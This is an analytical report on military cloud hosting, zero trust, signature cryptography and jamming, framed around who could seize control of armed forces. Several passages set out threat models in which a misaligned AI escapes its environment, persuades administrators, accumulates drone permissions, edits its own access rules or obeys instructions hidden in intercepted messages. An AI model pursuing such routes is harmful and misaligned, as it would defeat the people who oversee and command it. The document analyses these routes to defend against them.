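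DISA also expects a level 6 cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial product. This is useful because millions of commercial users find faults that might go unnoticed for years in a small military system. But an enemy can rent the commercial version and study it for as long as they like. Any flaw they find may also exist in the Secret copy, although they would still need access to that copy to exploit it.

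NATO is buying similar clouds. In November 2025 its communications agency, the NCIA, signed a contract with Google Cloud for an air-gapped system to serve a center in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of the war. Google designed the system to run without a connection to the internet or to Google's cloud. This should prevent Google from switching the system off remotely, but NATO still has to trust the updates it loads, as Poland does with Maven.

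### What separate customers share

Two customers of the same cloud may never see each other's data and still depend on the same login system and staff. The provider's login system identifies each user. Its administrators can start, stop and move the customers' machines, its programmers write the updates, and its support staff fix whatever breaks.

A signing key is a secret key that the provider uses to sign login tokens. When a user logs in, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the user's computer then shows to the mail server or the map. The server checks only that the token's signature is valid and doesn't ask for the password again. Stealing the signing key is therefore worse than stealing one person's password, because the thief can make tokens for anyone whose server trusts that key.

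### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge tokens for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacks for the US government, explained how they did it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

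The key should not have worked here, because it was for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, and Microsoft kept separate keys for businesses and governments. But customers had asked for one place where their software could look up both sets of keys, and Microsoft had not properly updated the code that was supposed to tell them apart, so some business systems accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

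The key was also past its planned retirement date of March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them at all after that process contributed to a large outage in 2021. It had no alarm to warn anyone that an old key was still in use.

The hackers read the mail of 22 organizations and about 500 individuals. Their victims included the commerce secretary, the American ambassador to China and a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They could have opened far more mailboxes, and Microsoft thinks they held back to avoid detection.

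Officials said at the time that none of the breached systems or stolen data was classified, and a person familiar with the investigation said the hackers had not hit military or intelligence agencies (Fortune, 2023). A State Department spokesman later repeated that the hackers had reached only the department's unclassified system (AFP's *US State Department says 60,000 emails taken in alleged Chinese hack* (2023)).

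Microsoft's cloud for government customers uses a separate network and identity model from the commercial one, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government*. The stolen key should therefore have been useless there. But the consumer and business keys were supposed to be separate too, and a coding error broke that separation. The Secret cloud was better protected, because a hacker with a perfect forged token would still have had to get onto SIPRNet to use it.

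The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft of the key and, nine months after the discovery, could not confirm any of them. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a computer crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

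Robert Joyce, a Board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had since seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve. Yet in January 2024 the company disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. The group also accessed some of its source code. If the classified clouds are close copies of the commercial one, some of that code may run in both, and reading it would help an enemy look for flaws in systems it could not yet reach.

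### The engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon required anyone handling its sensitive data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft's engineers were all over the world, and its managers thought hiring enough Americans for the work would cost too much. So for nearly a decade it had paid "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to act as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the system.

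An engineer in China accepted a repair job and met an escort on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort copied them into the government's cloud. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions each month. The contractor advertised a job at $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but listing technical skills only as preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a command with a harmless name did something malicious. He also said the engineers could have disrupted only a limited range of systems.

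The work covered impact levels 4 and 5, which are for unclassified material, including some that directly supports military operations. ProPublica did not report any such arrangement in the Secret or top secret clouds, and it found no proof that any engineer had attacked the Pentagon's systems. Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data, that escorts were trained, and that an American employee reviewed requests. A former Microsoft vice president said audit logs could reveal problems. Logs are a safeguard, but an escort who didn't understand a command probably wouldn't have flagged it for review.

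Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work that month. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain the Pentagon's systems. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan the company had submitted, which ProPublica obtained, mentioned neither China nor foreign engineers.

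The Pentagon's new rules, issued in September 2025, were less strict than Hegseth's post. They ban staff from adversarial countries but still allow other foreigners, according to ProPublica. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give others access to, and providers must record who gave each command, that person's country of origin and who escorted them. These rules deal with the main weakness, provided that Microsoft can find enough skilled programmers willing to work as escorts.

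Escorts could end up in the same position with an AI. If a provider let an AI agent write maintenance commands and had an employee approve them, the agent would be faster and perhaps more skilled than the employee checking its work. A rule about nationality would not help. The requirement that escorts understand the code would help a lot, but it would get harder to meet as the AI improved.

### A day without Amazon

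On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of companies' services, including the messaging apps Signal and Snapchat, as well as the website of Britain's tax authority. No attacker was involved. By Amazon's account, two copies of an automatic program were updating the network addresses of a database that many other Amazon services rely on. The slower copy replaced the current list of addresses with an outdated one. The other copy then deleted the outdated list, which left the database with no address.

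Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but the services that depended on the database took most of the day to recover. Some problems spread beyond Virginia, and Amazon warned that customers elsewhere might be unable to update their users' access permissions because that function relied on the Virginia region. Commanders might need to change permissions during an attack, for example to cancel a stolen login.

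No public report describes any effect on Amazon's Secret or Top Secret regions, and a Secret region's closed management plane should have kept the fault out. But those regions closely resemble the commercial ones, so they may well run the same program. An accident that depends on unlucky timing is unlikely to hit every copy on the same day, but an attacker who had broken into several copies could choose a day to make them all fail.

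Amazon opened its second Secret region two days after the outage. Until then, its customers with secret data had only one. They can now run their software in one region and keep a spare copy in the other. The copy will protect them against a fire or flood in either region, but it will protect them against an intruder only if it has a separate login system and separate administrators.

### Whether the military would do better alone

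The usual alternative to a commercial cloud is a server room that a military office runs itself, which is probably less secure. In the weapons programs that GAO audited in 2018, Pentagon testers guessed a password within seconds, and fully testing a security fix could take months. After the State Department reported the stolen-key attack on June 16, 2023, Microsoft blocked the key and repaired the flaw for all its customers by July 3. A hundred separate offices would almost certainly have taken longer to make the same repair, and some would never have finished it.

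Large providers can also pay for specialists whom a brigade headquarters could not hire. The difference this makes is hard to measure, because neither side publishes enough about its break-ins to compare them. The 2023 case is mixed evidence. Microsoft had not noticed the hackers. The State Department's own security team found them with an alert it had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert worked only because the department had bought Microsoft's premium license, which included a log of who opened which mail. The Commerce Department had not bought it, so its staff could not review what the hackers had done before Microsoft notified the department. Microsoft could record more than most customers could have recorded themselves, but it charged extra for access to the logs. The Board recommended that all providers include such logs free of charge.

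The providers also differ greatly in how much one stolen secret could expose. Where it can, Google keeps a database of the tokens it issues, so a forged token would have no matching entry. Amazon derives narrow signing keys for each customer's users, and each signed request permits only one specific action. Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys. Any of these practices would have made the 2023 theft less damaging. With four suppliers, therefore, even a very bad mistake by one company need not expose everybody.

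That advantage depends on where the software runs. Each program normally runs on one cloud, and moving it to another can take months of work. Leaving also gets harder as customers use more of a provider's services, and a DISA official quoted by ExecutiveGov said that once military users move to one of the big clouds, they want all the related services that come with it.

Using several clouds can make outages more common. Suppose that each provider is down one day in 500, a made-up figure, and that the failures are independent. A kill chain that runs entirely on one cloud stops one day in 500. If its map is on Amazon's cloud and its targeting software is on Microsoft's, it stops about one day in 250, because a failure of either cloud is enough to stop it. Splitting the chain would leave an intruder in one cloud with control of less of it, but the staff would face more interruptions unless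 they kept a spare copy of each program on the other cloud.

### What control of the host would allow

Someone who controlled the machines that run a headquarters' software could certainly cut off access to it, as Amazon did by accident in Virginia, and could also read most of the data passing through it. Encryption protects data in storage, and newer designs try to lock the provider's own staff out of running machines. In July 2026 AWS (2026) advertised "zero operator access" for Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model on its unclassified government cloud. Such designs should help against a bribed or careless administrator, but they help less against an intruder who can alter the hardware or the software that enforces the lock.

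Altering data takes more skill, because the intruder has to understand the program well enough to move the truck on the map without breaking anything. None of the three cases involved altering data. The engineers in China came closest to having the opportunity, since they supplied commands that changed the system.

Whoever controls a cloud host can use the powers of the programs running on it, even without any authority to task forces. Suppose an air operations center's software runs on rented machines and signs its orders with a key stored there. An intruder who controlled those machines could use the key to send a bomber a valid order without anyone in the center acting. If three headquarters that could each task a tenth of the force all used the same cloud, whoever controlled it might be able to task 30 percent, even though no officer's login would allow more than 10 percent.

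The center could prevent this by keeping the signing key off the cloud. If an officer has to sign each order with a key on a personal card, and the aircraft's own computer rejects any order without that signature, the intruder cannot forge an order. The intruder could still show the officer one target and send a different one to be signed. To catch this, the center would need a separate device that displays the order just before the officer signs it. Zero-trust access rules would not be enough alone, because the machine that checks them may belong to the same host.

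Whoever controls the hosting layer can therefore mostly read, alter or block access to data. They can issue orders only where the hosted software can already do so without a person, which is probably rare today. Maven and Ukraine's Delta, which also depends on hosts outside the armed forces' control, mostly leave the final step to people. If armed forces automate that step, whoever controls the cloud will gain the power to issue orders, even if the cloud contract stays the same.

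An AI model that merely runs on a cloud does not control it. In the arrangement that AWS advertises, Claude outputs a request for an action, and the customer's own program controls whether it is carried out. A misaligned model would have to escape its isolated environment to reach the host, or persuade an administrator to help. Reaching the host would be much easier if the provider had already given an AI the administrator's job.

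The provider's power to cut off service could also be useful. If a model in a rented data center began sending orders that nobody had approved, the provider's staff could shut down the machines running it within minutes. Nobody could promise to stop a thousand drones in flight that quickly. Commanders may not like a company having the power to shut down their systems in a war. In the Secret regions, they could hold the shutdown controls themselves, as long as those controls don't depend on the login system, which an intruder would attack first.

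## Zero trust: dividing the network again by permission

Someone who steals a login to a military network may gain far more access than its owner needed. On the US Army's 2025 prototype, for example, any user's password opened every application. Zero trust is meant to prevent this by checking every request for access, wherever in the network it comes from. If it works as intended, armed forces can connect their systems and still keep most users, including most AI tools, from giving orders to most weapons.

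### Gates inside the network

Older networks concentrate their defenses at the border. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then walk around the boarding area unchecked. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published the paper as a guide for unclassified civilian systems, but the Pentagon defines zero trust in much the same way.

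Segmentation adds gates inside the network's border. Suppose a base has 1,000 computers on one network. An intruder who takes over one computer can try to break into the other 999. If engineers divide the network into 100 segments of ten, the intruder can try only nine directly and has to get through a gate to reach the rest. In microsegmentation, the finest version, every server or small group of servers has its own gate.

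These gates deliberately restore the separation that incompatible systems created by accident, and engineers can test them and let useful data through. But they exist largely as software settings. An administrator could open a hundred of them with one rule change, whereas nobody could make the Army's and Navy's old computers compatible that quickly.

In an ordinary segmented network, a gate may admit anything that comes from a trusted segment. Under zero trust, a request from a computer in the same office has to pass the same checks as one from a hotel room.

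### One request for video, another for control

Rose and colleagues divide the work among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant each request, a policy administrator sets up or shuts down the connection, and an enforcement point acts as the gate. Permission covers one resource for one session and doesn't carry over to other resources.

Suppose a captain at a headquarters wants to watch video from a drone that is following the truck with the missile launcher.

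1. The captain's targeting application asks for the video. The enforcement point in front of the video server holds the request and consults the policy engine.
2. The engine checks who the captain is, whether the laptop is a known one with current security fixes, and whether the rules let this headquarters watch this drone. It may also consider the time of day and whether the captain usually makes such requests.
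3. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The administrator issues a temporary credential, and the enforcement point opens a path to that drone's video and nothing else.
4. The captain clicks a button to send the drone around the far side of a hill. Steering is a different resource, so the engine has to decide again. Under the rules only the drone's crew may steer it, so the engine refuses, and the video keeps playing.

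If the headquarters needed control, the crew could hand it over, and the engine could grant it to one named pilot for 20 minutes. A thousand people could watch the drone over the same network while only one person flew it.

A thief with only the captain's password would fail the check on the laptop. An intruder who controlled the laptop could watch the video and anything else the captain was allowed to see, but could not move the drone. That intruder's taskable share would be zero. The intruder could still alter any records the captain was allowed to edit, and a crew might act on the altered records.

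The protection also depends on where the enforcement point is, because an enforcement point cannot check anything that happens behind it. If the one for steering commands is at headquarters, an intruder who breaks into the drone's ground station has already bypassed it. Rose and colleagues therefore recommend putting each enforcement point as close as possible to what it protects. For a drone, the best place is probably its own computer, which could reject any command without a valid signature.

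### The Pentagon's deadlines

The Pentagon published its zero trust strategy in November 2022. It contains 45 capabilities under seven headings, such as users, devices and data, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon releases zero trust strategy to guide DoD cybersecurity priorities*. Planners broke these down into 152 activities. The Pentagon expects to complete 91 of them by September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Those 91 make up the "target level", the minimum the Pentagon thinks it needs against known risks, and the other 61 make up an advanced level.

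Some of the work is clerical. The first activity in *DoD Zero Trust Activities*, a list from the Pentagon's chief information officer, is for each military organization to identify all its users, including software with its own accounts. A policy engine can't properly evaluate a request from an account that nobody knew existed, and AI agents will add many software accounts.

In July 2025 the Pentagon extended the target level to all classified and unclassified systems and to operational technology, according to the DoW CIO, the same office under the department's new name. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as a base's power supply or fuel pumps. The guidance for it followed in November 2025 and lists 105 activities, 84 of them at the target level, MeriTalk reported. Slides from the DoW CIO (2025) give these dates:

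| Systems | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology, unclassified and Secret | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology, unclassified and Secret | Fiscal 2030 (provisional) | Fiscal 2033 (provisional) |
| Weapons | No date | No date |

Zero trust is reaching weapons last, although an intruder would most need to control them for a takeover. In an audit, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Pentagon had generally done what Congress required in a 2022 defense law by writing a strategy, principles and a reference design, but had not finished its policies for weapons, operational technology and critical infrastructure. The slides, which are more recent, mention weapons only as an area into which the program is expanding.

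The latest public measure of progress across the department appears to be from February 2025, when the Pentagon's 58 components had completed 14 percent of their target-level activities, or about 13 of the 91 each on average. Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the zero trust office, said they were "not anywhere close to being done". With 31 months left, they would reach only about 30 percent by the deadline at their average pace since the strategy came out. The pace has probably picked up, since large organizations spend the first years of such a program planning and buying, but the Pentagon would have to publish a new figure to show it.

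On November 9, 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity service, which it called the "critical first layer" of the design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Civilian agencies are late too. GAO found that most large agencies had complete plans for zero trust, but only five had carried out the federal guidance (Bracken, 2026, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*).

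### What the tests measured

A few military networks are far ahead of the average. The DoD CIO reported that, after testing, the Navy's Flank Speed, a cloud service for email and documents, had delivered all the target-level activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms* reports that DISA's Thunderdome network design passed 152 zero trust exercises in April 2025. The strategy also has 152 activities, so the testers presumably ran one exercise for each.

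These results are good evidence that the military can build the controls, but weaker evidence about how far a skilled intruder would get, because an intruder needs only one path that the exercises missed. A more informative test would give attackers one ordinary user's laptop for a month and count the accounts, records and weapons they reached. Flank Speed is also an office system with modern software and a single owner, so zero trust is much easier to install there than on a destroyer.

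The Air Force may recently have had an unplanned test of zero trust. In November 2026, three people told Reuters that hackers had breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Cloud One runs scores of applications on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company. One application handles pay, another combines air defense radar data from across North America, and a third tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

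Good internal gates should have confined a hacker who got in through the pay system, but without them the hacker might have reached the radar data. Reuters could not establish how far the intruders got or whether they stole anything, and the Air Force would not comment. Two of the sources said the intrusion was discovered during an upgrade to the system, which is mild evidence that routine monitoring had missed it. According to *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026), experts took the breach as a sign that zero trust is a moving target. A network that passes every exercise one year can fail the next because someone has added a badly configured application.

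### Whoever writes the rules

Zero trust takes power from ordinary accounts and concentrates it in the policy engine and policy administrator. Rose and colleagues warn that someone with access to the engine's settings could make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator could open resources that should stay closed. Even an intruder who can only read the tool that stores the rules can learn which accounts are most worth stealing.

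Suppose that one engine controls access to 1,000 drones and that each pilot is allowed to fly one. A stolen pilot account then has a taskable share of 0.1 percent. The engine's administrator might not be allowed to fly any drone, but can write a rule that grants the right to fly all of them. Counting only the orders each account can give today would miss the administrator's account, which is the most dangerous one on the network.

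Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to the rules. They also suggest running copies of the enforcement system in several places, so that an attacker can't stop all work by knocking out one. But the copies don't protect against a bad rule that spreads to all of them. To limit that damage, each service could run its own engine, and two people could have to approve any change that affects weapons. Limits in the drones' own flight software would add another defense, as long as no rule in the engine could change them.

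The military has good reasons to prefer one common system. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, said that without a standard architecture the military "won't be able to drive at the speed required" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). Defenders who know one design can work on any network that uses it. The services could get most of that benefit by sharing a design but keeping separate engines and administrators, though a flaw in the design would still affect them all.

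### Weapons that cannot run the checks

Many weapons have computers designed decades ago to accept any correctly formatted message that arrives over their cable or radio. Some don't have the processing power to verify a signature. Others could with new software, but the military would first have to test that the change didn't interfere with flying or firing.

Engineers can put a modern gateway in front of such a weapon to make the checks for it. This protects the weapon from an intruder on the wider network, but not from a technician's infected laptop plugged in behind the gateway, because the weapon still accepts whatever reaches it there.

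A radar guiding an interceptor may also update the missile many times a second, too often for a policy engine in another state to approve every update. Rose and colleagues say a check made "sometime recently" can be enough for a given transaction. The radar and launcher could therefore verify each other when they connect, then exchange data freely until the engagement ended. An intruder who took over the radar after that check could misuse the connection until the next one.

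Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run a mix of zero trust and older border defenses while they modernize. For an armed force, that period could last as long as its oldest weapons stay in service. Commanders could reduce the risk by connecting those weapons in one direction only. For example, a ship's old missile system could report how many missiles it has left through hardware that physically cannot carry messages back. Headquarters would get the count but would have to order a launch by some other means.

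### An AI with a valid pass

Zero trust checks who is making a request and whether the rules allow it, but not whether the requester's aims are good. Rose and colleagues give the example of a dishonest human resources employee, who can still open the employee database because the job requires it. Similarly, commanders might authorize an AI planning tool to task 40 bombers. If the tool is misaligned, its bad orders will carry a valid credential, and the engine will approve them.

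Engines that look at past behavior may catch some of this. An account that normally requests two bombers looks suspicious if it requests 40 at 3 a.m. But if a tool plans large strikes every night, a wrong one would not stand out.

A compromised agent can also be hard to spot because an attacker may not need to steal its login. Rose and colleagues warn that someone could trick a software agent into using its own permissions on their behalf. "The Confused Deputy" (1988), by Norm Hardy, describes this problem. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write to a company's billing file so that it could record charges. A user who had no such permission asked it to save debugging output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the bills. The compiler had no way to tell which of its permissions to use for whom.

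An AI agent that reads intercepted messages and can also task drones could make the same mistake if an enemy hid an instruction in one of them. Hardy favored tying permission to each request. Under that approach, an agent working for a lieutenant could do only what the lieutenant was allowed to do, even if it had just helped a general.

Tobin South and colleagues apply a related idea to current AI in "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025). They propose that an agent carry a credential that names the person it acts for and states what that person has allowed it to do. The credential would build on the standards that websites already use for logins. A military version might let an agent move three named drones within one valley until 3 p.m., but forbid the agent from renewing the permission or passing it on.

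If the agent would otherwise control 200 drones, this limit would cut the share it can task at any moment from 100 percent to 1.5 percent. The limit would protect less well over a whole day, because an agent that keeps asking for three more drones, each time with a plausible reason, could eventually send all 200 to the wrong place. The engine therefore needs to count the total number of drones an agent has received, and a person should review the results before that number gets large.

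Narrow permissions also slow an agent down. If 100 enemy drones attack a base at once, an agent that has to ask for three interceptors at a time will probably lose. Commanders could approve a broader emergency permission in advance, limited to attacking unmanned targets in the airspace over the base for ten minutes. The agent would have its widest powers when people had the least time to watch it, but those powers would not let it attack a city.

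None of these limits would hold if the agent could edit the rules. Organizations were already using AI to manage network security in 2020, when Rose and colleagues wrote that how such agents should prove their identity to the policy engine was an open question. They noted that an agent might log in with only a key stored in a file, while a human administrator would need a password and a second proof of identity. An AI that maintains the policy engine needs stricter checks than a human administrator, and it should not be able to change the rules on its own permissions.

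### The mathematics behind every gate

The captain's identity card, the temporary credential and the crew's commands to the drone can all rely on digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker who wanted to work out the secret key from the public one would have to solve a mathematical problem that should take far longer than any attacker has.

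If someone found a fast enough way to solve the math problem behind a signature method, the network's access checks would accept forged signatures. This would expose every key that used the method, while the hackers who stole Microsoft's signing key in 2023 had only that one. The Army and the Navy could have different suppliers, clouds and administrators and still depend on the same few signature methods.

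On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that some of the cryptographic methods in use across the internet are weaker than people had believed. Each company had discovered this on its own while testing AI models it had not yet released. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there before anyone found them. The companies did not name the affected methods and are withholding how they found the weaknesses. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

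Two days earlier, outside experts had said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Both statements can be true, because a weakness can make an attack much faster without making it practical. If a new method cut the work of finding a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years instead of 11 trillion. The key would still be safe, but people would reasonably worry about the next improvement.

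ONCD, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), three US federal offices responsible for cybersecurity, said on December 2 that the AI companies' discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA, which sets encryption rules for classified and military systems, urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It told them to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not currently approve for those networks. Larger versions of established methods may serve as a stopgap where equipment cannot yet support the new standards.

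The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. New encryption can't protect messages they have already recorded. A forged order, however, works only while weapons still accept the old signature method, so the military loses nothing if it replaces that method before anyone can forge signatures. It therefore still has time to protect the power to task, but protecting the power to see data is more urgent.

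The timeline depends on the equipment. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027. The NSA wants operators to identify older equipment that they cannot update. Some of it will be the same weapons that cannot run zero trust checks, and the military may have to replace their hardware or take them off the network.

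Moving everything to the new standards would create another shared dependency, because the two main ones both rely on mathematical structures called lattices. Earlier that week Anthropic had published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind them. The company said its method posed no practical danger but left it "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST has also standardized a signature method that doesn't use lattices. Drones could require two signatures on each order, one based on lattices and one not, so that a forger would have to break both. The second signature would make each message longer, which would be a burden on a slow radio link.

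Otto reports that officials now care as much about how quickly an organization can replace its cryptography as about how strong that cryptography is. Quick replacement relies on software updates, and a weapon normally accepts an update because the update carries a valid signature. If an enemy learned to forge those signatures before the military replaced them, it could send its own update instead of the real one. The military should therefore replace the signatures on software updates before any others.

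## Jamming and cut links: whether war divides the network anyway

Access checks and signatures matter only while messages get through, and in a major war many won't. Contested communications are links that an enemy is jamming, cutting, intercepting or using to send false signals. A skeptic could argue that contested communications make the worry about takeover moot, because a serious enemy would break a joined force back into units that fight alone, and a hostile AI at the center would have nobody to give orders to.

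Ukraine is the best place to test this claim, because both armies there jam heavily and depend on networks. Their links break all the time, but both have worked hard to reconnect, and where they couldn't, they have increasingly relied on software that keeps working without a link.

### What jamming has done in Ukraine

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver is using. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the closer transmitter has a large advantage. If a drone is nine kilometers from its pilot and one kilometer from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaching it is 81 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Pilots therefore tend to lose the link near the target, when they need it most. Jammers can also drown out the satellite signals that a weapon navigates by, or imitate them (spoofing) so that the weapon miscalculates its position.

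In 2023 researchers at RUSI, a British defense think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. They also found roughly one major Russian jamming system for every 10 kilometers of front. Air defenses also brought drones down, so jamming can't account for all the losses. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes a shift during 2023 from jammers on multi-ton trucks to devices weighing between 1 and 30 kilograms.

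Russian jamming made Ukraine's guided weapons much less accurate. The accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Ukrainian military data show that the hit rate of GMLRS guided rockets fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Better Russian air defenses explain part of that decline. Ukrainian jamming also stopped 45 percent of Russia's long-range attack drones and decoys from reaching their targets in late 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*.

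These figures are weaker evidence for a divided network than they look. The jammers mostly attacked the satellite navigation that the shells, rockets and long-range drones relied on. The order to fire had already reached the crew. A hostile AI at headquarters could have ordered the same launches, though jamming would have made more of them miss.

Small drones that pilots steer by live video provide better evidence, because they do need a link. Jamming made them harder to use, but the armies used far more of them. Ukrainian companies built more than 2 million in 2024. Drones of all kinds caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. A study from the Australian Army Research Centre likewise found that uncrewed systems spread faster as the war went on. In a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Kasapoglu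 counts AI-supported battle networks among the war's central changes. Both armies lost a great many drones to four years of jamming, but they still connected more of their forces.

### One satellite network for a whole front

Ukraine became less vulnerable to hundreds of Russian jammers by using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Its terminals aim narrow beams at satellites overhead, so noise from a jammer on the ground interferes less. Ukraine had about 47,000 terminals in December 2023 and around 200,000 by the fall of 2025, including civilian ones, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). Military units use the terminals to watch drone video, coordinate artillery and connect command posts. Using Starlink also made Ukraine more dependent on a single American company.

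The risk became obvious on the night of July 24–25, 2025, when Starlink failed worldwide and Ukrainian units lost it for about two and a half hours. A jammer that covers a few kilometers can't cause an outage that wide. A Starlink executive attributed the outage to the failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network", according to *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that crews flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). He later reported another failure "along the entire front", according to UNN's *Commander of the SBS "Madyar" reported on the suspension of Starlink's operation*.

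People have also cut Starlink service on purpose. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Elon Musk had ordered an engineer to turn off coverage near Beryslav in the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the fall of 2022 (The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Engineers reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals, disrupting drones, artillery and a plan to encircle Russian troops (Brovko's *Reuters: Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*).

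In early February 2026, a Starlink cutoff helped Ukraine. At the request of Ukraine's defense minister, SpaceX switched off every Starlink terminal in the country that was not on a list approved by his ministry, The Star (2026) reported. Russian troops had also been using Starlink, and the Polish research institute OSW (2026) concluded that their communications got worse.

The October 2026 limits on Starshield, SpaceX's military service, affected Ukraine again. On October 14, drones began losing their connection above 160 kilometers an hour. The next day the threshold dropped to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). One Ukrainian corps saw links drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometers an hour while the drones kept moving, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations,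 disrupting military* (2026). At that speed, a drone travels 300 to 670 meters before its pilot regains control.

An open-source project that Kuragina cites recorded 71 percent fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than the previous month's average. One day's count is noisy, and this one includes only documented hits. But a Ukrainian commander also said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

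President Trump denied responsibility for the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine, but two American officials and a Western one said it came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). The limits ended on October 24, but in November President Volodymyr Zelensky said they were back. He said SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed a technical issue (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). On November 27 a senior member of the Ukrainian military said the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

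So whoever controls the network can, at least in principle, cut service by place, terminal or speed. This doesn't let them task a Ukrainian drone, but they can choose which units are able to communicate, and so keep the rest of a force from coordinating against a takeover. A hub like Starlink could therefore be very useful to an attacker even though it can't task any units itself.

The same control could also stop an attack. If a hostile AI were steering hundreds of drones through Starshield, the American government could probably disconnect most of them within minutes. What the drones did next would depend on their onboard software.

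### How forces keep working when links break

The oldest method, command by intent, needs no equipment. Western armies usually call it mission command. Commanders state the purpose of an order and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. For example, a commander might tell an artillery battery to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dawn, rather than to fire at specific coordinates at 4:10. If the battery's radio fails at 3:00, its officers can still choose targets that serve the purpose.

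This works only if commanders explain their orders. Russian leaders were averse to giving subordinates "the context to exercise judgement", according to a 2022 report quoted in RUSI's *Working Fast And Accurately, Russian Drones And Missiles Are Finding And Destroying*.

Command by intent also helps against forged orders. If a battery's officers know that the army plans to cross a bridge on Thursday, they will question an order on Wednesday to destroy it, even without a second sensor or a clean data layer. But a forged order that states a false purpose could mislead them for a long time, because they would expect to act without further instructions.

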